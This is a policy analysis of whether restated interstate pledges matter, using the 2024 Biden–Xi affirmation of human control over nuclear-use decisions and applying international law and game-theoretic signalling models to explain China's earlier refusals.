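# Do interstate commitments that restate existing policy have real value?

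## The 2024 US–China statement and what it means to restate a policy

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Peru, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had announced a plan to do otherwise, and the United States had publicly held the same position for two years. This report uses the term "restating pledge" for a commitment between states to a policy that each already follows, declares, or is legally bound to follow. States often make such pledges, and critics object that they require no sacrifice and change nothing.

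The Lima statement is one sentence long. According to the White House readout, the official American summary of the meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence does not mention artificial intelligence (AI), but it appears in a paragraph about AI, just before a line on developing military AI prudently. The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same words but replaces "affirmed" with "stressed" and omits the line on military AI.

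The nuclear sentence came last in the main body of the Chinese text. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested that this might reflect reluctance in Beijing, but the placement is thin evidence. Less than four hours after that text appeared, the ministry's spokesperson published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which lists human control among the "common understandings" of the meeting, uses the American verb and restores the caution about military AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, went further than either government by using the phrase "human control, instead of AI" in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

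Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that day that the sentence was the first such statement by the two countries and a foundation for later work on nuclear risk and AI safety, according to the White House transcript. "You need to start somewhere," he said. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he described a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces". When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not."

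The United States and China have returned to the subject since Lima. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same week, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met and reached agreements on nuclear risks (Scripps News, *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China*, 2026).

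### What each government was restating

The United States had already published this policy in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the periodic public statement of US nuclear strategy. In it, the department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) traces the term to a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a weapon has a human in the loop if it can engage only targets that an operator has selected and authorised. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop an action that the machine has already chosen.

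Britain and France had taken the same position. In June 2022 the British government promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. That August, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the paper committed the three countries to "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons.

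Three weeks before Lima, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), forbade agencies to use AI with the intent or purpose of removing the human from the loop in presidential nuclear decisions. Agencies could obtain waivers for some of the framework's other requirements but not for its prohibitions, as the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* explains. Even this ban reaffirmed longstanding policy, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense (2024).

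The American formula is wider than the one Biden and Xi affirmed at Lima, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American one also covers the actions that inform that decision, such as judging whether an apparent missile attack is real, and the actions that carry it out. Under the Lima statement, a president who ordered a launch because of an AI system's false warning would arguably still have kept human control over the decision. The United States therefore made no new concession at Lima, and it asked China to commit to less than it had already committed to on its own.

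The American policy has outlasted the Biden administration, though not all the documents containing it have. The Trump administration repeated the "in the loop" promise in May 2026, in its national report for that year's NPT review conference. A month later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". On its face, that includes the framework containing the nuclear ban. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex. Congress had already endorsed a version of the principle in the defence act for fiscal year 2025.

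Outsiders knew much less about China. The Lima statement was China's first of this kind, according to Connecticut Public's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear decisions* (2024), a report by NPR's White House correspondent. Beijing had until then resisted a public declaration, as Nover wrote in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). That September, it had also declined to endorse a conference document in Seoul with a similar line. Outsiders therefore had to infer China's practice. Chinese defence white papers had long placed the nuclear missile force under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, through which Xi controls the armed forces, and a leadership that guards that authority closely has little reason to delegate it to software. This shows who gives the order, but not how far automated systems shape the warnings and options that reach that person,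 and no foreign government could inspect those systems.

When a reporter asked whether Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan replied only that the two sides had not had this agreement at their summit in Woodside, California, a year earlier, and now they did. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 contains the broader principle that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems must stay under human control. Most likely, the United States repeated in Lima a policy it had already declared several times, while China declared for the first time a practice it probably already followed.

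### Practice, declaration and law

That "probably" matters, because restating pledges differ in what stands behind them.

In the simplest case, both sides promise to do what they already do. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union each told the United Nations that they would not station nuclear weapons in orbit, and neither had any there. The 2024 Lima statement is the same kind of promise if China does already keep people in charge of its nuclear decisions. Neither side has to change anything when it makes such a promise, so any value the promise has must come from its effect on later choices or on other governments' beliefs.

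Restating a policy can still require a change in conduct if one side has not been following it. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. China said it did not do this, but US officials believed it did. The pledge restated both governments' declared policy, but if US officials were right, China would have had to change its conduct to keep the promise.

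A promise may also repeat what the law already requires. According to both readouts from Lima, the two presidents agreed on the importance of "upholding" the UN Charter, a treaty that has bound China and the United States since 1945. The best-known case is the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed to Ukraine their existing duty not to use force against it. In such cases the duty exists without the new promise, so the promise can only draw attention to the duty, name a beneficiary or make a breach more damaging politically.

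A pledge can fall under more than one of these headings, and governments may disagree about which one fits. Promises also differ in form, which is separate from their content, and those differences are easy to confuse too.

Declaratory policy is what a state tells the world about how it would use its weapons, which may differ from its plans and practice. In the declaratory policy section of the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States commits not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the NPT, and otherwise reserves them for "extreme circumstances". The president separately approves guidance on how the armed forces would use the weapons, and the secretary of defense reviews the plans. A government can change its declaration without changing its plans, or the reverse, but the plans are secret, so foreign observers see only the declaration.

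A political commitment is a promise between states that is not legally binding. Unlike a general declaration, which need not have a recipient, it is made to another state, which can complain about a breach but has no legal claim. The Lima statement is a political commitment. The two governments signed no common text, and each published its own summary. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania research centre Perry World House, states that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not made formal commitments to renounce it. Sullivan classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction rather than arms control, which he said concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. The Congressional Research Service's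 *Nuclear Risk Reduction* makes a similar distinction and treats risk reduction as the less formal of the two.

A treaty binds its parties under international law and usually sets out how a party may leave. In the United States, it normally needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves, not on its label. In 1978, in a dispute between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean continental shelf, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that even a joint communiqué could be a binding agreement if its terms and circumstances supported that reading.

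A declaration that a state makes alone can be legally binding if the state intends it to be. The leading authority is the ICJ's judgment of 20 December 1974 in the *Nuclear Tests* cases. Australia and New Zealand had asked the Court to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers publicly stated that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be France's last. The Court held that these statements bound France. It reasoned that a declaration creates a legal obligation if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound by it, even if no other state accepts it, replies to it or gives anything in return. The form of the declaration is not decisive, and some of the French statements were remarks at press conferences. By nine votes to six, the Court concluded that the applicants had in effect obtained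 what they wanted and that it had nothing left to decide.

The Court added that judges should interpret a state's words restrictively when they limit its freedom of action, so the judgment does not make every statement of nuclear policy legally binding. Twelve years later, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, a chamber of the same court refused to treat a statement by Mali's president as binding, partly because the two countries could have concluded an ordinary agreement if they had wished to. That reasoning weighs against treating the Lima statement as legally binding, since the two presidents met in person, with their advisers, and could have signed a binding agreement if they had wanted one. A declaration by one state may therefore be more binding than a statement two states affirm together.

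### Judging whether a pledge changed anything

None of this settles whether a pledge that restates existing policy has any effect, since a political commitment can change what governments do and even a treaty can fail to. Testing for an effect requires comparing what the states did after the pledge with what they would have done without it.

Nobody can observe what the states would have done without the agreement, and the obvious substitutes, such as comparing signatories with non-signatories, are misleading. Suppose that ten states sign a pledge and ten others do not. Five years later, nine of the signatories are keeping to the policy, against six of the others, a gap of 30 percentage points. If eight of the signatories would have kept to the policy anyway, the pledge accounts for only one state, or 10 points. Crediting it with the other 20 points would be a mistake, because they come from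 a selection effect, in which the states that found the policy easy were the ones that chose to sign.

This problem is most severe for pledges that restate existing policy. Most of their signatories were already complying, so one would expect perfect compliance afterwards even if the pledge did nothing. Showing that neither country has since automated its nuclear decisions would prove very little about the Lima statement's effect, because Sullivan himself saw no imminent prospect of either doing so.

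Better evidence comes from times when a state's reasons for keeping the policy weaken, such as after a change of government, during a crisis, or when a technology makes the renounced option attractive. Other useful evidence includes the behavior of comparable states that made no such pledge, and which earlier documents later ones borrow their wording from. In May 2026, for example, a new US administration reaffirmed the nuclear principle despite its hostility to much of its predecessor's AI policy. The wording follows the 2022 review almost phrase for phrase, including the phrase "in the loop", which does not appear in the Lima statement. This suggests that the reaffirmation reflects continuity inside the US government more than anything Biden and Xi affirmed.

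It is harder to tell whether the Lima pledge influenced China's 2025 white paper. The paper came a year after Lima, and China had earlier avoided committing itself on the nuclear question, so the pledge may have contributed. But India, which had made no such bilateral pledge with Washington, also declared in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Perhaps Lima helped make the position normal, or perhaps most nuclear-armed states would have adopted it anyway.

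Besides compliance, a pledge could affect what a rival believes and plans for, or what the two sides manage to negotiate next, even if neither would ever have broken the promise.

Defenders of pledges that restate existing policy claim four benefits. Whether a government agrees to make the pledge may reveal something about its intentions. Shared wording may give states a common rule to coordinate on where each previously had only its own. Leaders who have promised publicly may face worse consequences, at home or abroad, if they reverse the policy. And an easy agreement may give officials experience, working habits and text to build on when they negotiate a harder one.

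## Why a free promise may carry no information

Critics of pledges like the Lima statement argue that a government that does not mean its promise can affirm human control as easily as an honest one, so the promise does not help a rival tell them apart. Yarhi-Milo, in *International Security*, describes this as the basic intuition behind one influential account of how states judge each other. On that account, observers should ignore an act that requires no sacrifice, because governments with good and bad intentions can both perform it.

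Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines them as messages that require no sacrifice to send, are nonbinding and cannot be verified, but may still affect what the listener believes. The Lima statement fits this definition because it is a political commitment that required no sacrifice to affirm and that neither side can verify.

People can have reason to tell the truth even when talk is free, because the listener acts on the words and the speaker usually cares how the listener acts. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a company that wants to hire a woman named Sally for either a demanding job or an undemanding one, but does not know how able she is. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job if able and be miserable in it if not, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and the company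 cannot easily monitor her work, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will call herself able either way, and the company learns nothing by asking. Her words are free in both versions, but they inform the company only when what she wants it to believe depends on the truth.

### How much two rivals can tell each other

The United States and China have some common interests and some conflicting ones, so neither version of Sally's story describes them well. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed this intermediate case in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and chooses a message to send. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender wants the receiver to be somewhat mistaken, always in the same direction.

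Suppose that a number between 0 and 1 measures how firmly a government intends to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons. Its rival considers every value equally likely and relaxes its own precautions according to its best guess of that number. The government would like the guess to be 0.1 higher than the true value.

Exact claims cannot work here. A government at 0.5 would claim 0.6, the rival would learn to subtract 0.1, the government would then claim 0.7, and the claims would soon be uninformative. Vague claims can still work. Suppose there are only two messages, and governments below 0.3 send "weak" while those above it send "firm". On hearing "weak", the rival guesses 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and on hearing "firm" it guesses 0.65. A government at exactly 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it does not care which message it sends. A government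 at 0.2 would like a guess of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. It truthfully sends "weak" because "firm" would exaggerate its position by more than it wants.

This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The dividing line is 0.5 minus twice the sender's bias. If the bias is 0.05 instead of 0.1, an equilibrium can have as many as three messages. If it reaches 0.25, the lower range disappears, every government sends the same message, and the rival learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that honest communication always takes this form, with the sender reporting only the range in which the truth lies, and that it can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, so the theorem still holds.

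Applied to nuclear diplomacy, the model implies that a free promise carries information only if some governments choose the less flattering message. No government is likely to announce that it only weakly intends to keep humans in control, so in practice that message would be silence or a refusal to make the promise. If every government will affirm human control whatever its plans, the affirmation carries no information about those plans.

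Any such game also has a possible outcome in which nobody communicates. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to match words to facts, which makes the receiver right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin call this the "babbling" equilibrium, and it exists however closely the two sides' interests align. They consider it absurd as a prediction about people who share a language and have no reason to lie. People normally start from what the words usually mean and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. In their view, a listener can reasonably dismiss a message as not credible, but not as meaningless. Chinese and American officials understand each other's assurances but doubt the motives behind them.

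### Aumann's game

The Lima statement is mostly about what the two governments will do, which raises a further difficulty because they can still change course after making it. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A message is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two friends want to eat together and one names a restaurant, her message passes both tests. If her friend believes her, she will want to go there, and she has no reason to name a restaurant she does not plan to visit.

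In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a game in which a promise passes one test and fails the other. In the version below, each government either keeps humans in control of its nuclear weapons (C) or hands that control to machines (D). The first number in each cell is the government's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival plays C | Rival plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Government plays C | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
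| Government plays D | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If the rival keeps humans in control, the government does best by doing the same, because it gets 9 instead of 8. If the rival delegates, the government does best by delegating too, because it gets 7 instead of 0. Both outcomes are therefore stable, but both governments prefer the one in which humans stay in control.

Suppose the government promises to play C. If the rival believes the promise, it will play C itself, and the government will then want to keep its word, so the promise is self-committing. But a government that has already decided to play D also wants the rival to play C, because it gets 8 if the rival plays C and only 7 if the rival plays D. It will therefore promise C too. Since the government makes the promise whether or not it intends to keep it, the promise is not self-signalling. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) quotes Aumann's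 conclusion that an agreement to play the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do".

Both governments do better if both play C, but a government may still choose D because C is worth nothing if its rival plays D. Let *p* be the government's estimate of the probability that its rival will play C. Playing C is then worth 9*p* on average, and playing D is worth 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. C is better only if *p* is greater than 7/8, or 87.5 per cent. A government that is 80 per cent sure its rival will play C expects 7.2 from keeping humans in control and 7.8 from delegating, so it delegates. On Aumann's reasoning, a promise from the rival cannot raise that 80 per cent, because the rival would make the same promise if it were planning to delegate.

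The argument depends on a delegating government being better off when its rival does not delegate, as the payoff of 8 implies. If that payoff were 6, a government planning D would want its rival to play D too, and would have no reason to promise C. For nuclear weapons, though, Aumann's assumption seems right. A rival whose leaders decide for themselves is probably slower to strike and cannot launch because of a software error alone, so any government would prefer such a rival, whatever its own plans.

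Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that in practice talk would still do a good deal to help players reach the better outcome. One reason is that it matters whether players decide or speak first. In a 1988 paper that Charness quotes, Farrell argued that Aumann's objection is compelling if a player decides what to do before choosing a message. The objection is less clearly compelling if the player sends the message first, because a player who expects others to believe the promise then has a reason to keep it. In laboratory tests, Charness found that most players kept promises they made before choosing what to do.

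Neither government had announced any plan to automate nuclear decisions before Lima, so the promise most likely came before any such choice, which probably favours the pledge's defenders. But governments repeat their promises. If one of them later chose in secret to automate, it would have every reason to keep affirming human control, and its rival could not tell whether an affirmation came before or after that choice.

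### Which game nuclear rivals are playing

The value of a promise depends on how governments rank the outcomes, and Aumann's payoffs are only one possibility. Three rankings lead to quite different conclusions. The payoffs below are one government's, and its rival ranks the outcomes the same way.

| How the government ranks its options | Both keep human control | It alone delegates | It alone keeps human control | Both delegate | What a promise can do |
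|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control is best whatever the rival does | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | Nothing, since neither side needs it |
| Human control is best only if the rival keeps it too | 9 | 8 | 0 | 7 | Perhaps help both sides reach the better outcome |
| Delegating is best whatever the rival does | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | Nothing, since neither side will keep it |

If human control is best whatever the rival does, a government will keep it without a pledge. If delegating is always best, the governments face a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs Farrell and Rabin use, each government delegates and gets 6, although both would get 7 by keeping humans in control. A promise to keep humans in control fails both tests, because the government making it wants the rival to believe it whether or not it is true, and has no reason to keep it once the rival believes it. Only something that changed the payoffs,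 such as inspections backed by penalties, would help.

There is a good case that nuclear command belongs in the top row. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives two technical reasons why governments will not hand over the launch decision to AI. The system would have to resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate the data it receives, which has proved very hard, and developers have no record of nuclear wars to train it on. Both problems remain even if a rival automates its own forces. A country with missile submarines that could survive an attack also has less need for a machine's speed, since its leaders can wait and still retaliate. The Chinese leadership's wish to guard its own authority also does not depend on what a rival does.

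Other pressures do depend on the rival. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024), a paper for the John Quincy Adams Society, a US foreign policy network, describes the United States and China as competing to build AI into their nuclear command systems. If one side can strike faster, the other side's leaders have less time to check whether a warning is real, so an automated response becomes more attractive to them. If they adopt one, their rival faces the same problem. Guerra adds that some experts are now less confident that the United States could retaliate after a first strike, and that it could therefore adopt a "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Russia already has a partly automated system of this kind, the Soviet-era Perimeter. On this account, human control is worth keeping only while the rival keeps it too, as in Aumann's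 game.

Some governments might even prefer to delegate launch decisions to a machine, whatever their rivals do. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. A machine that would launch automatically makes the threat more believable. A government that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war may want automatic retaliation for a similar reason. But the machine could start a war by mistake, and no leader could stop it. Because of that danger, few governments are likely to rank delegation first, and even Perimeter, as Guerra describes it, is only semi-autonomous.

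For the decision to launch, the most convincing view today is that human control is best whatever the rival does. This fits Sullivan's view that the risk was not imminent, but it may not stay convincing. *Nukes and AI*, a conversation on the newsletter ChinaTalk, discusses what happens when AI systems outperform humans at tasks for which governments have insisted on a human in the loop. If a machine became clearly better than an officer at telling a real attack from a false alarm, the technical case against delegation would weaken. A government's choice might then come to depend on what it expected from its rival, and only in that case could a promise affect the choice.

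The Lima statement also leaves out the warning, analysis and planning that come before a launch decision, where the incentives to compete are already strong. Guerra quotes General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command in 2024, on the advantages that AI offers for decision-making, and says China's armed forces are seeking similar advantages. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a nonprofit based in Washington, reports a concern among its scientific advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient for nuclear security. A sceptic can fairly object that Biden and Xi promised restraint only where neither government had much reason to abandon it.

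### What would make the promise costly

If free promises are uninformative, a government can try to send a costly signal instead, meaning an act or statement that a state with other intentions would be unwilling to copy. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by creating an audience cost, a penalty they suffer only if they fail to follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

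Sunk costs work only by revealing what a government already wants. Once it has spent the money, the expense gives it no reason to keep its word. Tied hands change its later incentives, because breaking the promise brings a penalty. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating these two functions, signalling and commitment, which scholars of international relations had often confused. A single act can do both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a government must pay for mobilisation whatever happens next, but that it also improves the government's chances if war comes. In Slantchev's model, which includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again, so even expensive signals are less reliable than Fearon's result suggests.

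Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) extended the scheme to four types of costly signal. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI.

| Type of signal | When the government pays | Examples from Imbrie, Daniels and Toner | Does the Lima statement qualify? |
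|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | In advance, whatever happens later | Licensing rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities | No, neither government had to spend anything |
| Reducible costs | In advance, but later actions can offset the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily | No, for the same reason |
| Instalment costs | Over time, after making the commitment | Continuing verification, tools that account for the use of AI chips | No, it requires no inspection or reporting |
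| Tied hands | Later, and only if the government breaks its word | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies | Possibly |

Imbrie and colleagues count even one-sided policy statements as ways to tie hands, so a promise that two presidents affirmed to each other and then published should qualify at least as well. But breaking such a promise brings a penalty only if someone finds out about the breach and is willing to impose one. A government that secretly automated its launch decision might face no penalty until a leak or a war exposed it.

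Governments could in principle send signals that demand more of them than a promise does. A government could spend heavily on communications that would survive an attack, so that its leaders would have time to decide. It could invite foreign observers to exercises in which officers practise handling a launch order. Guerra recommends a US law denying funding to fully autonomous nuclear command systems, and a president could not repeal such a law alone. To prove human control to inspectors, a government would have to reveal how its command system works, and an enemy could use that knowledge to disable it. Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge this tension between transparency and security in AI signalling generally, and it is unusually severe for nuclear weapons.

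The problem is harder when a promise must hold over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states, and they identify two obstacles. First, the balance of power may shift, so that a penalty that deters a government today is trivial compared with what it could later gain by breaking its word. An aggressive government could then promise restraint, wait until it was strong enough, and renege. Second, a government's intentions may change, either because its leaders change or because the same leaders come to want different things.

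Their case is more extreme than the Lima statement, since lasting dominance over every rival is a bigger gain than a faster nuclear response. But the point about changing intentions still applies. Even if the statement had perfectly revealed Biden's intentions, he left office nine weeks later, and the promise passed to a president who had not made it.

### Why free words may still tell a rival something

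In Crawford and Sobel's model, a free promise can still convey some information, even if it is vague, when the two sides' interests partly align. The United States and China both want to avoid a nuclear war that neither intends. If one of them keeps humans in control, it does not want the other to believe wrongly that a machine could launch its missiles, because that belief could push the other side into more dangerous preparations.

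A little information may also be enough to change a decision. In Aumann's game, a government delegates when it is 87 per cent sure of its rival but not when it is 88 per cent sure. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a rival may forgo preventive war if it becomes only somewhat more confident that the United States will not threaten its survival. A weak signal could therefore sway a rival already close to its threshold, but it would do little to reassure a deeply suspicious one. Nobody outside the two governments knows how close either is to its threshold.

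For a free promise to carry even that much information, some governments must be unwilling to make it. A government that builds an automatic system to deter attack might be unwilling, because the system deters only if the enemy knows about it, and promising human control would undermine that strategy. Aumann's game leaves out this motive, since a government in the game that plans to delegate always gains by hiding its plan. If the motive is real, the promise gives a rival some evidence that it is not facing such a government, though it could still be facing one that automates secretly for speed. The Soviet Union's decision to keep Perimeter secret during the Cold War, despite the apparent advantage of publicising it, is a reason to doubt that governments act on this motive.

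Reputation gives governments another reason to be honest. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, treats diplomacy as cheap talk between states that meet in repeated disputes. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate afterwards and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. States therefore have a reason to tell the truth even when a lie would help them today, which gives others a reason to listen.

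Whether this deters lying depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a false promise of human control would bring a government a gain of 1, but if its rival discovered the lie and stopped believing it, the government would lose 0.3 in each of its next five disputes. The total loss would be 1.5, so the government would expect to gain from lying only if the chance of discovery were below two thirds. A rival can often expose a bluff in a crisis by refusing to back down. It has no similar way to test a promise about how a nuclear command system works internally, and it may never learn the truth. Sartori's mechanism therefore gives less reason to believe the Lima statement than to believe an ordinary diplomatic threat, though a government that wants to be believed in trade or climate talks might still hesitate to lie.

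Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, looks instead at how the listener may react. States that come to see another state as hostile often build arms, realign their alliances, mobilise troops or even strike first. A government that makes a threat risks provoking such a response, so it will hesitate to make one unless the issue matters to it. Even a free threat can therefore be informative. A reassuring statement like the one at Lima carries much less of this risk, so a rival can learn less from it. Openly refusing to affirm human control does risk alarming rivals, so on Trager's reasoning they may learn more from a refusal than from an agreement.

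## What agreeing or refusing to restate a policy reveals

A rival can learn from a government's promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons only if sincere and insincere governments make that promise at different rates. Suppose an observer is 80 per cent sure that a rival is reliable, meaning that it will keep human control. This is like drawing the rival at random from 100 states, 80 of them reliable. If 90 per cent of both reliable and unreliable states would sign a pledge, 72 reliable states and 18 unreliable ones sign. Reliable states still make up 80 per cent of the signatories, so the observer learns nothing from the rival's signature. If only 45 per cent of unreliable states would sign, nine of them do. Reliable states then make up 72 of the 81 signatories, so the rival's signature raises the observer's confidence to about 89 per cent.

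The size of that rise depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on how high they are. If 20 per cent of reliable states and 10 per cent of unreliable ones would sign, a signature would also raise the observer's confidence to 89 per cent. That nine-point rise would be enough to change a government's decision in Aumann's game, where it keeps humans in control only if it is more than 87.5 per cent sure that its rival will too.

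Refusals can carry more information than signatures. Suppose 80 of 100 states are reliable, and that reliable states sign 90 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 45 per cent. Eight reliable states and 11 unreliable ones then refuse, so an observer who sees a refusal should be only 42 per cent confident that the state is reliable. But this holds only if reliable states seldom refuse. If they refuse 60 per cent of the time, for reasons unrelated to their nuclear plans, and unreliable states refuse 70 per cent of the time, a refusal lowers the observer's confidence only from 80 to 77 per cent.

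An unreliable state might hesitate to sign because it wants to advertise an automatic system to deter an attack, or because it fears losing credibility if a rival discovered that its pledge was false. A government that has not decided whether to automate may also not want to give an argument to officials who oppose the idea. A pledge also invites questions about which systems it covers and who checks them, which a government with something to hide would prefer to avoid.

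None of these reasons seems strong for a one-sentence statement with no follow-up. Nobody can measure the rates, because no state is known to have fully automated its launch decision. But it seems more plausible that unreliable states would sign something like the Lima statement 80 per cent of the time than 45 per cent. At the 80 per cent rate, a signature raises the observer's confidence from 80 to 82 per cent.

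### China's refusals before Lima

China did not agree at the first opportunity, which is the best reason to think its agreement at Lima meant something. Before Biden and Xi met in Woodside in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* cited unnamed sources who expected them to pledge to ban AI from the control of nuclear warheads. Experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) thought this would be the easiest AI agreement to reach. "Even the craziest dictator can probably agree," said Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official. The presidents agreed only that their experts would discuss AI risks. They set up no formal talks on nuclear command, and Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes a report that Sullivan would instead keep talking with Wang Yi, China's senior foreign affairs official.

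In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French declarations. He called human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", The News International reported, and suggested that the five permanent members of the Security Council affirm it together. That summer Tarun Chhabra, who directed technology policy at the National Security Council, said that all countries should sign up. By then the White House had disclosed that China refused, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). This is the American account of private talks, and China published no account of what it had rejected or why.

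A conference in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI publicly tested whether countries would endorse human control over the use of nuclear weapons. On 10 September 2024, about 60 of the nearly 100 countries present adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that called for "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, wording that the United States, Britain and France had used in 2022. China did not sign, and its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Russia did not sign either, but the organisers had not invited it, so its absence is not evidence of its position. Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024.

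China may have refused the Seoul text to keep its options open on AI in early warning and planning, since that text, unlike the Lima statement, also covered the actions that inform a nuclear decision. This is more plausible than the explanation that China planned to automate its launch decisions. If it had, it must have dropped the plan in the ten weeks before the Lima statement or decided to lie, and nothing public suggests either. Wanting to keep its options open would not set China apart from the United States, which signed the Seoul text and is also pursuing AI for early warning and planning.

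Distrust of American motives explains some of China's record. China often resists texts about "responsible" practices because it considers the word political and vague, the Carnegie Endowment scholar Tong Zhao told Breaking Defense in 2023. Reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, may also play a part, according to Lawfare. The United States had also already bound itself to the policy, so it was offering China nothing new. But Washington also wanted the Lima statement, and Xi agreed to it.

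China may also have been bargaining. American officials had shown how much they wanted the pledge, which gave Beijing a reason to withhold it until it got something in return. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan, so it was willing to use nuclear dialogue as leverage. But it finally gave the pledge to a president who had nine weeks left in office and little to offer. Neither government has disclosed any concession made in exchange.

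Another possibility is that China wanted a different promise. Since 1964 it has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2024 it proposed a no-first-use treaty among the NPT's five recognised nuclear-weapon states. On this view, a pledge about who decides to launch leaves out the more important question of when a launch is permissible. This may explain some of China's lack of enthusiasm, but the Lima statement does not mention first use, so China cannot have made a no-first-use pledge a condition of agreeing.

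Secrecy fits the sequence better than any of these. China has a smaller nuclear force than the United States and tells outsiders little about it. At the UN in October 2025, its delegate argued that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and allow for differences between nuclear forces. The Seoul formula refers to "all actions", so it would prompt far more questions about sensors, software and communications than the Lima sentence would.

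Other countries' behaviour also suggests that refusals often have little to do with plans to automate. About 40 of the countries at Seoul did not adopt the blueprint. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so most of them had none to automate. A year earlier, the United States had removed a similar clause from its own proposed declaration on military AI. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said many governments had welcomed the clause but it risked becoming "a stumbling block" to endorsement. Lawfare could not establish which governments besides China had objected.

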